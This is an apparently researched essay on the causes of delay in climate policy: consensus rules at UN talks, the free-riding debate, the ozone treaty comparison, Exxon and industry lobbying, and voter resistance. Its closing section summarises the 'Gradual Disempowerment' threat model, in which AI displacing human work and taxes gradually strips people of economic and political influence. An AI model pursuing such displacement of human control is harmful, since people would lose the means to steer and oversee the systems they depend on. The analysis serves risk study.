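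### How the climate talks came to need consensus

The 1992 convention required its first conference to adopt rules of procedure. When the conference met in Berlin in 1995, the draft rules included options for majority voting on substantive decisions. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters insisted on consensus. Adopting the rules also required consensus, so the voting rule never passed, and every conference since has applied the draft rules without it.

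Consensus means that nobody formally objects, but in practice the chair decides what counts as an objection. In 2010 the Mexican chair declared a text adopted despite Bolivia's protest, and in 2012 the Qatari chair did the same despite Russia's. But a chair can hardly ignore a large oil exporter with allies, so a small group of countries can demand weaker wording in exchange for letting a text through. The threat of an objection affects drafts long before the final session.

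At COP31 the Saudi-led group used this power against the mention of fossil fuels. It also refused a target of 35% electrification by 2035 that referred to "clean energy", according to European Parliament Research, which reports growing calls to reform the consensus rule. The EU and its allies used the same rule to reject the final draft. Chatterjee and Kung report that an agenda item on how the talks make decisions also ended without consensus and moves to the next session.

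Majority voting would have produced stronger texts, perhaps sooner, but whether it would have lowered emissions is less clear. A majority could outvote Saudi Arabia on the wording of a decision but could not make it cut oil production. Governments can also tax coal at home without a UN decision.

### Do governments wait for each other?

If free-riding drove the delay, governments' climate policies should depend on what other countries do. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018; journal version 2020) looked for signs of this in policy data, archives and interviews with decision-makers, and found little evidence of it. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without a treaty to deal with free-riding. They think the pattern is better explained by conflict within each country between people who would lose from climate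 policy and people who would gain.

Several episodes fit their account. Finland began taxing carbon in 1990, and Norway and Sweden in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. After George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, the EU and Japan ratified it anyway. No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020.

Other episodes fit less well. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. When Canada left Kyoto, its environment minister said the protocol could not work without the United States and China, and Japan and Russia refused a second round of limits on similar grounds. These statements may have been excuses. Canada was far above its limit, and blaming China was easier than explaining why. The EU's 2007 pledge is a clearer test. The EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 regardless of what other countries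 did, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable cuts. Only the last third of the 30% cut depended on other countries. The EU judged that they had not made comparable cuts, and kept to 20%.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in the same journal, in *Comment*, that the challenge rests on two supposed predictions of the theory, that governments match each other's policies and that they do nothing without a treaty. But free-riding can occur without either. Suppose each of the ten countries can cut emissions by any amount, and each further unit costs more than the last. A government that considers only its own country will cut until the next unit costs 1, the benefit its country keeps. For the world as a whole, it should continue until the next unit costs 10. If the cost of the next unit rises in proportion to the amount already cut, the country makes a tenth of the cuts it should.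 Because each unit is worth 1 to the country whatever the others do, its government has no reason to respond to their policies.

If governments free-ride by doing too little because most of the benefit goes abroad, their policies will be modest but won't depend on what other countries do. Aklin and Mildenberger observed much the same pattern, and they partly accept this point, writing that free-riding and domestic conflict predict the same behaviour in many cases. Their evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that governments wait for each other, but much less against this version of free-riding.

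Sweden taxes petrol and heating fuel at more than $100 per tonne of CO2, while the United States has no national carbon price. If free-riding caused the delay, the United States should have the higher price, because a large economy keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of CO2 does about $190 of harm worldwide. If the harm is proportional to the size of each economy, the United States, with roughly a quarter of world output, bears nearly $50 of it, and Sweden, with about half a percent, bears about $1. National self-interest alone would therefore justify a US carbon price of almost $50 a tonne and almost no action by Sweden.

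The comparison is rough, partly because Sweden introduced its carbon tax as part of a reform that cut income tax, and long gave industry a lower rate. Estimates of the harm from emissions have also risen a great deal. In the early 1990s Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for bringing climate change into economic models, recommended a starting tax worth less than $2 per tonne of CO2. A US president who followed that advice would have seen little national gain in acting. The higher estimates have since removed that reason for inaction, but the US still has no national carbon price.

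Jeff Colgan and colleagues go further than Aklin and Mildenberger and reject the view that climate change is a collective-action problem at all, according to E-IR, an international relations website. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, instead combines the two explanations. It argues that the costs of action fall mainly on fossil-fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. Governments that give in to this pressure then stay out of cooperation, which looks like free-riding from abroad. On this view, the cost of 3.5 in the example is partly political, because a government responds to the costs that organised groups complain about, which can be much higher or lower than the cost to the country.

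### Penalties for outsiders

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a remedy in which club members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country example, joining without a tariff leaves a country 2.5 worse off, however many others are already cutting, because its own cut costs it 3.5 and brings it a benefit of 1. A tariff that costs a non-member more than 2.5 makes joining worthwhile, and no country pays it once all have joined.

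Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. Without tariffs, no stable group formed. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

A club has to start large to draw in outsiders. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of only 0.4 on an outsider, because it buys only part of what the outsider sells. Four members together impose 1.6, which is too little to make anyone else join, so the club stays at four. Seven members impose 2.8, which is enough to make the remaining three join. Tariffs also raise prices for the members' own consumers, and outsiders may retaliate.

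The EU's carbon border charge is the nearest thing to a real trial of Nordhaus's penalty. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the CO2 released in making them. The charge is linked to the price of permits in the EU's carbon market, and importers can deduct any carbon price the producer paid at home. It is much weaker than Nordhaus's penalty because it covers only these goods and is being phased in. It first applies to 2.5% of the emissions for which EU factories used to get free permits, and reaches 100% in 2034.

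Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. The same year, China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. The deduction gives both countries a reason to price carbon themselves, since they can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. But China had planned the extension for years, and one year of a charge this small cannot show whether penalties change what governments do.

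The charge has made the negotiations harder. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries complained at COP31 about the harm from such trade measures. These countries see their exports being taxed by a rich bloc that emitted far more than they did in the past. Inside Europe, the charge also protects steelmakers from cheaper, dirtier imports, which made it politically possible to take away their free permits. A theory of domestic conflict explains this protection just as well as a theory of free-riding does.

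### The faster response to ozone loss

Governments have dealt much more quickly with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam that also harm every country. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Like CO2, CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere and stay there for decades or longer, so the harm depends on every country's accumulated emissions, and each country has an incentive to free-ride.

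| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with a defensible estimate | 1974 | 1979 |
| First framework treaty | 1985 | 1992 |
| Binding limits adopted | 1987 | 1997 |
| Binding limits in force | 1989 | 2005 |
| Emissions peak | late 1980s | not yet |

The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, came into force 15 years after the warning about ozone depletion, while the Kyoto Protocol came into force 26 years after the Charney report. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office.

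Even with this response, the ozone layer is expected to take decades to recover. WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the amount of these substances over Antarctica peaked only around 2000. It cites the UN-backed assessment of 2022, which expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after the 1974 warning. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next full assessment for the end of 2026.

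Unusual weather made the Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, quotes an estimate by the scientist Paul Newman that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000. The recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% would leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

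### Why ozone was easier

The clearest difference is what the largest producer stood to gain. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates for the United States. Limiting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. It would gain about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and about $3.6 trillion if everyone joined. Kyoto would have cost the country about $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits.

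The precise figures are unreliable, and higher estimates of climate damage would make Kyoto look better, but the gap between the two cases is very large. With CFCs, the United States was Olson's exception, the member that gains enough to act alone. It didn't need a solution to free-riding before it acted, and it had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

The ozone estimates also suggest that a government can act quickly for distant benefits if the cost is low enough. Many of the avoided deaths were decades away, some among people not yet born, and the US government still counted them and acted.

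The cost was low partly because the industry was small. The US company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only around 2% of its revenue. Spray cans could switch to other gases immediately. Refrigerators were harder, and manufacturers said in the mid-1980s that they had no good substitute ready. DuPont had largely stopped looking for one around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it seemed likely again. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) shows that much of the technical progress came after the treaty. Cheap substitutes made limits easier to accept, but the prospect of limits had also led companies to develop those substitutes, much as subsidies spurred the development of solar panels.

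These differences explain why the United States acted, but not why other countries did. Britain and France had large CFC producers and resisted deep cuts for years, and China and India at first stayed out. The protocol gave such countries two reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs, or certain products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, a penalty like the one Nordhaus later proposed for carbon. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol's Multilateral Fund, which WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes, still helps developing countries meet their obligations.

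The sums are small by climate standards. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. That is about $230 million a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that rich countries promised for climate. The total is also well below the treaty's technical panel's estimate of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), though the secretariat calls the package adequate.

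The ozone treaty also has the voting rule that the climate talks lack. A two-thirds majority, including most rich and most developing members, can tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members. The parties have always reached consensus on such changes, perhaps because a country that can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

Another explanation is that governments acted faster on ozone than on climate because only ozone produced a crisis. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and contrasts swift action on ozone with the slow-moving climate problem. British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, two years before the treaty, and it alarmed the public. But researchers did not have firm evidence that CFCs caused the hole until just after governments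 had signed, and the ban on spray cans came seven years before anyone knew of it. The crisis may therefore have sped up the treaty without causing it.

### The ozone treaty and a greenhouse gas

Ozone and climate differ in so many ways that the comparison alone cannot show which difference mattered most. A later episode in ozone policy holds more of those differences constant. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down too.

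Avoiding HFC emissions protects the climate in every country, so governments have the same incentive to free-ride as they do with a CO2 cut that has an equal effect on warming. Yet almost all parties to the Kigali Amendment have met their first targets, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The 2022 ozone assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The US Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty like Kyoto, approved the amendment by 69 to 27 in 2022. American chemical companies had lobbied for it because they made the replacement gases.

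This suggests that a shared atmosphere alone does not stop governments from acting. Defenders of the free-riding theory can fairly reply that HFCs are cheap to replace, while fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy. That reply narrows the theory's claim to say that free-riding holds back expensive cuts that a country would not make for its own sake, while cheap or profitable cuts can go ahead without a world government.

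Some free-riding may persist even here. Factories release HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, as a by-product, and scientists measure more of it in the atmosphere than countries' reports can account for. In November 2026 the parties responded by asking for more research and encouraging countries to share their data voluntarily.

For CO2, the theory explains why countries' combined pledges fall so far short of the goal, and why governments have never agreed on penalties strong enough to close the gap. It does not explain why many governments subsidise fossil fuels, which encourages people to burn more. The International Monetary Fund estimated that governments spent $1.3 trillion in 2022 on keeping fossil fuel prices below the cost of supply. That figure was unusually high because energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine and governments wanted to protect households, but they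 had spent hundreds of billions in ordinary years too. A country that ended these subsidies would save money whatever other countries did, so the reasons for keeping them must be domestic.

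## How did fossil-fuel companies and other threatened interests slow the response?

The people who lose from climate policy are usually easier to organise than those who gain. Suppose a law would cost ten coal companies $100 million each and bring each of 300 million people a benefit worth $10. The gains would total $3 billion and the losses $1 billion. But each company has reason to spend millions on stopping the law, and ten companies can coordinate easily, while few people would spend an afternoon campaigning for a $10 benefit.

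Fossil-fuel companies lose money as soon as a climate law takes effect, while most of the benefits come later, which makes the contest more uneven. Makers of clean equipment would gain sooner, but many of them start up only after a policy has created a market.

Incumbents are the firms, workers, regions and governments whose income or power depends on fossil fuels. Lock-in gives them more to defend, since the owner of a coal plant built to run for another thirty years could lose all that income. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one, because a bill must get through every stage and its opponents need to stop it at only one. A bill with a 70% chance at each of four stages has a 24% chance of becoming law. If opponents halve its chance at one stage, that falls to 12%.

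### What Exxon's scientists expected

Some of the companies with the most to lose understood the problem early. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by staff of Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections, which the researchers compared with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019.

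Ten of the 16 projections by Exxon's scientists (63%) agreed with the observations. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, and counting each set once gives 10 out of 12 (83%). A second test allowed for differences between the CO2 levels the scientists had assumed and the actual ones, and 75% of the projections passed it, whichever way they were counted. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as in academic and government models of the period. The scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that it had been detected.

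A projection with a wide uncertainty range passes such tests more easily. Four of the 16 projections came from outside researchers whose work Exxon's staff had copied into their reports. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. But the documents are public, some of them in ExxonMobil's own archive, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

In public, Exxon's executives cast doubt on climate science. An internal memo from 1988 advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013.

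ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon Knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. It told Fortune (2023) that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists and that it had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company had not addressed the study's specifics.

The reply is right that Exxon had no secret science. Five of the twelve documents were journal papers, and the US government had the Charney report by 1979, so the company did not keep officials from discovering the problem. But its scientists' good record makes its executives' statements harder to defend, because the executives were casting doubt on models that their own staff had built and found credible.

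### Selling doubt

Companies also campaigned together through the Global Climate Coalition, a US lobby formed in 1989. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, pieced together its history from tax records, archives, press reports and testimony to Congress. The coalition grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Oil and gas groups made up only about 15% of the membership on average, while electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up 45%.

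In December 1995, the month the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on climate, the Global Climate Coalition's own scientists were drafting a guide to climate science for its members. They wrote that contrarian theories "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account of greenhouse warming, according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. The coalition cut that part before releasing the guide and continued to cite the contrarians.

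The coalition then joined critics who accused Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter behind the finding, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman rebutted the charge, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. One IPCC official later called the attack "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition that October, and most of the large oil and car companies followed over the next few years.

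So the doubt campaign failed among diplomats, but it may have had more effect in Washington. In notes for a June 2001 White House meeting with the coalition, staff wrote that President Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input. However, staff tend to flatter guests in such notes, and the Senate had made ratification unlikely four years earlier. Brulle also points out that many other groups were lobbying against climate limits at the time, which makes the coalition's effect hard to isolate.

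### Paying for the numbers

As the science became harder to dispute, the industry put more weight on cost. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade association, had been paying economists at the consulting firm Charles River Associates for estimates since 1991. Franta (2021), in *Weaponizing economics*, explains how their 1997 study of a climate treaty arrived at its figures:

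1. The economists worked out how far emissions would have to fall below their expected path.
2. They assumed that people would achieve this mainly by using less energy, and raised the price of energy in their model until people did.
3. A clean source of energy could replace fossil fuels only at six times their price, or four times in the optimistic case, and it never got any cheaper.
4. They added up the lost output and gave no value to avoided warming or cleaner air.

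A calculation like this can only show a loss. The study put the cost to the United States at $105 billion in 2010, rising to $460 billion in 2030. Senator Chuck Hagel quoted the firm's estimates in support of the Senate's 1997 resolution against a Kyoto-style treaty, without mentioning who had paid for them. That autumn, industry ran a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work." Opponents in Congress continued to cite the firm against successive climate bills until 2015. When President Trump announced the first exit from the Paris Agreement in 2017, he cited a study by some of the same economists, who had moved to another firm.

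One of them, Paul Bernstein, told Franta that the cost estimates were sound but that he regretted not being able to tell "the whole story". He thought the models could properly compare two ways of reaching the same target, but that nobody should have used them to argue for doing nothing.

Industry money explains only part of the argument about cost. Independent studies, including those behind Sunstein's comparison with the ozone treaty, also suggested that Kyoto's costs to the United States would exceed its benefits. Senators who already disliked the treaty would probably have quoted some other figure. The least defensible assumption, which mattered most for the long-term figures, was that clean energy would stay expensive, and the fall in solar prices has since disproved it.

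### Accepting the problem and putting it off

Fewer opponents of climate policy now deny that people are warming the planet. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli, Levi and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve arguments that people use to justify doing little about the problem while accepting that it exists, and sorts them into four groups. The examples below are typical of each group.

| Strategy | Example | What it leaves out |
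|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | "We emit only 1% of the world's CO2." | Countries that each emit 1% or so add up to a large share of the total. |
| Push mild solutions | "New technology will solve this without restrictions." | Subsidies and mandates created much of the market for the new technology. |
| Stress the downsides | "A carbon tax hurts the poor." | A government can return the money to households. |
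| Surrender | "It is too late to stop it." | Each further tonne of CO2 adds to the warming. |

Carbon Brief's *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action* concedes that each of these arguments contains some truth. For example, poor households do spend a larger share of their income on energy, and not every government gives the money back.

Arguments for delay also appear where outright denial would win few votes. Timmons Roberts and students at Brown University studied testimony before legislative committees in Rhode Island and neighbouring states, where Democrats hold large majorities. According to the Institute at Brown for Environment and Society's *Understanding Delay on Climate Change* (2020), many witnesses had moved from denying the problem to warning about job losses, bad timing or the futility of action by a small state.

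These arguments are older than they seem. The Global Climate Coalition told Congress in 1990 that developing countries would have to join any agreement. An internal Exxon memo from 1989, quoted in Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, advised the company to put more emphasis on "costs/political realities". Companies used both kinds of argument from the start and relied more on the second once the first became less effective.

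Such a list can't be used to distinguish a tactic from an honest worry, because a steelworker who fears for a job and a lobbyist who wants to protect a coal mine may say the same thing. Stern (2020) points out in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that supporters of climate action can also delay it, for instance by insisting on sweeping change and rejecting smaller steps.

### Two billion dollars of lobbying

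US law requires paid lobbyists to report their spending, so lobbying is easier to measure than most other resistance to climate policy. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched nearly two million records for words such as "greenhouse" and "cap and trade", and found that organisations spent more than $2 billion on lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent the most, at $554 million, followed by fossil-fuel companies with $370 million and transport companies with $252 million. These three sectors and the big business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable-energy companies by about ten to one.

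Spending rose when a climate law looked possible. It stayed below $50 million a year until 2006 and reached $362 million in 2009, when Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress and had promised to limit emissions. It fell again after Republicans won the House in 2010.

Not all of the $2 billion paid for opposition. Utilities that burned mostly gas lobbied for limits on carbon, which would have hurt their coal-burning rivals more. Some companies belonged to one coalition that supported a climate law and another that opposed it. But the figure leaves out advertising and money for think tanks, and it doesn't measure results. Brulle cites a study of 98 policy disputes in which the side with more money had no consistent advantage, but the side defending the status quo had a large one.

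### What the share prices revealed

The Waxman-Markey bill offers a way to estimate how much companies slowed the response. The US House of Representatives passed it in June 2009. It would have capped national emissions at 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and let companies trade emission permits. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, and Senate Democrats abandoned it in the summer of 2010, a few votes short of the number they needed.

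Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, first had to find out which companies expected to lose from a cap on emissions. Because public statements were unreliable, they used a betting market in which people traded on whether the United States would adopt the cap. The price of a bet shows what chance traders give the event. Suppose the chance rises from 50% to 60% as an oil company's shares fall by 0.5%, after allowing for the movement of the whole stock market. If each ten-point rise lowers the shares by 0.5%, going from no chance to certain passage would lower them by about 5%. Using many days of prices helps to average out unrelated news. In an earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, Meng used this method to estimate that the cap would have lowered the value of listed companies by $150 billion.

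Meng and Rode then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying spending. Companies with more at stake spent more, whether they stood to win or lose. Using a model in which each company weighs the cost of lobbying against its effect on the bill's chances, Meng and Rode concluded that the expected losers got more for their money than the expected winners. Lobbying by both sides together lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago.

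They also estimated that the lobbying cost society about $60 billion, which is 13% of an earlier $467 billion estimate of the climate damage the bill would have prevented (Gabbatiss 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). The $60 billion figure is less certain than the 13 points because it depends on a forecast of emissions without the bill. US emissions fell below the bill's 2020 target anyway because of cheap gas and the pandemic.

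Even the 13 points depend on the traders' odds being roughly right and on companies behaving as the model assumes. The data cannot show why the losers did better. They may have been better organised, or blocking a bill may have been easier than passing one.

If the estimate is right, the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing with no corporate lobbying. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other reasons for its defeat: Senator Edward Kennedy's death cost the Democrats the 60th vote they needed to overcome a filibuster, President Barack Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was pulling Republicans to the right. But the estimate leaves out the twenty years of campaigning that had shaped what senators and voters believed before the bill arrived.

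The United States has gone 16 years without the national cap it nearly adopted. Multiplying those years by 13% gives about two years of expected delay from lobbying on this one bill, assuming a law passed in 2010 would have lasted.

### Laws that came undone

Many climate laws have not lasted. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes traced the fate of clean-energy laws in several US states. When a legislature first requires utilities to buy renewable power, nobody knows how large the effects will be, so the utilities may let the law through. Stokes calls this uncertainty the "fog of enactment". Once the utilities see what the law costs them, they work to weaken it.

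Ohio's legislature passed such a law almost unanimously in 2008. Legislators froze its targets in 2014, then cut them in 2019 and made customers subsidise old nuclear and coal plants. The utility FirstEnergy had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, Larry Householder, to get the 2019 law passed. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering in 2023. In Arizona, the parent company of the largest utility secretly funded a campaign to elect friendly regulators, who then decided how much homeowners would earn from their solar panels.

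Most of the lobbying Stokes describes was legal, and Ohio is an extreme case. But Ohio shows why the decision stage of the response lag can last so long. Supporters have to win again each time opponents return. Opponents did so nationally in 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the finding behind its climate rules.

Left-wing parties often don't hold firm on climate policy, even though their voters worry more about the climate. Matto Mildenberger, who had challenged the free-riding theory with Aklin, explained why in *Carbon Captured* (2020). Miners, steelworkers and car workers belong to unions with influence in left-wing parties, while their employers have influence in right-wing ones. People whose income depends on carbon therefore help write the winning party's policy, whichever party that is. Mildenberger calls this double representation. The US mineworkers' union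 fought Kyoto alongside the coal companies, and Hagel's partner in the 1997 resolution was Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia.

Mildenberger compared the United States with Norway and Australia. In Norway, unions and employers regularly help make policy, whichever party governs, and heavy industry won exemptions from the country's early carbon tax. Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a conservative government abolished it two years later. So giving incumbents a say can lead to an early but weak policy, while excluding them can lead to a stronger one that the next government repeals. Three rich democracies are a small sample, but the pattern also fits Sweden, with its lower tax rate for industry.

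### Voters who would not pay

Some opposition came from the public as well as from companies and unions. In November 2018 hundreds of thousands of French people in yellow safety vests blocked roads over a planned rise in fuel taxes. No oil company organised the protests. Many protesters lived outside big cities and needed a car, and the government had recently cut taxes on the wealthy. Within three weeks of the first protests, the government dropped the increase and froze its carbon tax at about €45 a tonne.

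Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre later surveyed the French about a carbon tax whose proceeds would go back to every adult in equal shares. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), they found that most people rejected the tax even though most would have gained money from it. People overestimated what they would lose and doubted that the tax would help the climate.

From 2019, Canada's national government charged for the carbon in petrol and heating fuel and returned about 90% of the money to households, so most got back more than they paid directly. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax", and by 2025 the charge was so unpopular that Mark Carney, the new leader of the party that had introduced it, set it to zero. He kept the separate carbon price for large factories, which voters hardly notice.

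Washington State voted on a carbon price twice in two years, which allows a rough comparison of voters' reluctance with the influence of company money.

| Ballot | Use of the money | Opponents' spending | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Cuts in other taxes | Under $2 million | 59% |
| 2018 | Clean energy and other projects | Over $31 million, mostly from oil companies | 57% |

The oil companies spent heavily only in 2018, and the proposal did slightly better that year. Their money may still have had an effect, because the two proposals differed and the 2018 version might have passed without the spending against it. In 2016, the state's main labour federation and several environmental groups had also refused to support a tax that would raise no money for their priorities. But voters rejected a carbon price that year without an expensive campaign against it. The state legislature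 adopted a permit market in 2021, and in 2024, 62% of voters chose to keep it. By then it was paying for buses, ferries and other services that people would have lost if it had been repealed.

Voters also had good reasons to value fossil fuels. Coal, oil and gas heated homes, made fertiliser and powered hospitals, and for most of the period no clean source could have replaced them at a similar price. China burned huge amounts of coal while nearly 800 million of its people escaped extreme poverty. After the study of Exxon's projections came out, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt pointed out in The Vibes (2023) that ordering ExxonMobil to stop producing would not have solved the problem: "All those products are being used by people and by industries and by cities".

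Countries without a powerful fossil-fuel industry were sometimes slow too. Switzerland produces no coal, oil or gas, yet it narrowly missed its target of cutting emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020, even though the pandemic lowered emissions in the final year. In 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights. The industry still had some influence there, as fuel importers had helped to force that vote. Two years later, 59% approved a climate law that relied on subsidies and contained no new taxes.

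Voters' resistance is therefore a separate cause of delay, but a limited one, because voters mainly resist policies that visibly raise the price of fuel. Their resistance does not explain why utilities in Ohio and Arizona fought renewable power, or why Exxon's chief executives disparaged climate models. Voter resistance and industry opposition also reinforce each other, because a campaign about the cost of petrol works best on people who already expect climate policy to leave them worse off.

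### New industries with something to defend

Companies that make solar panels, wind turbines and batteries now have factories, workers and profits of their own to protect. In China, clean-energy industries made up about 10% of the economy in 2024, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, so the government would want other countries to buy electric cars even if it cared nothing for the climate. The Texas Senate passed three bills in 2025 that would have held back wind and solar power. Business groups and landowners who earn rent from wind turbines objected, and the bills failed in the House.

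Supporters of US climate policy had hoped for the same effect nationally. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean energy and clean-energy manufacturing, and much of the investment went to districts that vote Republican. In August 2024, 18 Republican members of the House asked their leaders not to repeal the credits entirely. In July 2025, all those still in the House voted for a law that ended the credits for electric cars and phased out those for wind and solar power early, but kept most of the support for batteries and nuclear power. The other credits weren't saved because the new industries were too young and their supporters were too loyal to their party.

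New industries don't automatically push out old ones, either. In 2024, Chinese companies installed record amounts of solar power, but they also began building more coal-fired capacity than in any year since 2015, which adds to the lock-in.

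## Which causes of delay would recur if AI displaced people from economic and political life?

However hard fossil-fuel companies fought climate laws, they still needed workers and customers, and the politicians they lobbied still needed votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken this need for people, who would lose influence as a result. Their argument requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor an AI that seeks power. In outline:

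1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because none of them can run without human work, taxes and cooperation.
2. As AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more kinds of work, companies and governments need people less.
3. People then lose both kinds of influence. A strike, for example, achieves little at a company that can run without its staff.
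4. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive media, and AI makes it easier to pursue those rewards.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in the others.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle to meet even basic needs.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy things because they earn money by doing useful work for others. If employers replaced most workers with AI, that income would go to the AI's owners, and producers would cater to them or to businesses that AI systems run. Total output could still grow quickly. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but decide less and less, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer afford land,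 energy or food.

States also depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. A government that does not have to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

The evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments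 protect their incomes because pensioners vote. So votes can protect people whose labour the economy does not need, at least while other people are still working and paying taxes.

Displacing people from culture would change which ideas survive. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could keep such a belief in circulation with few human believers. This is harder to test than the claims about work and taxes, because nobody has seen a culture that did not depend on people.

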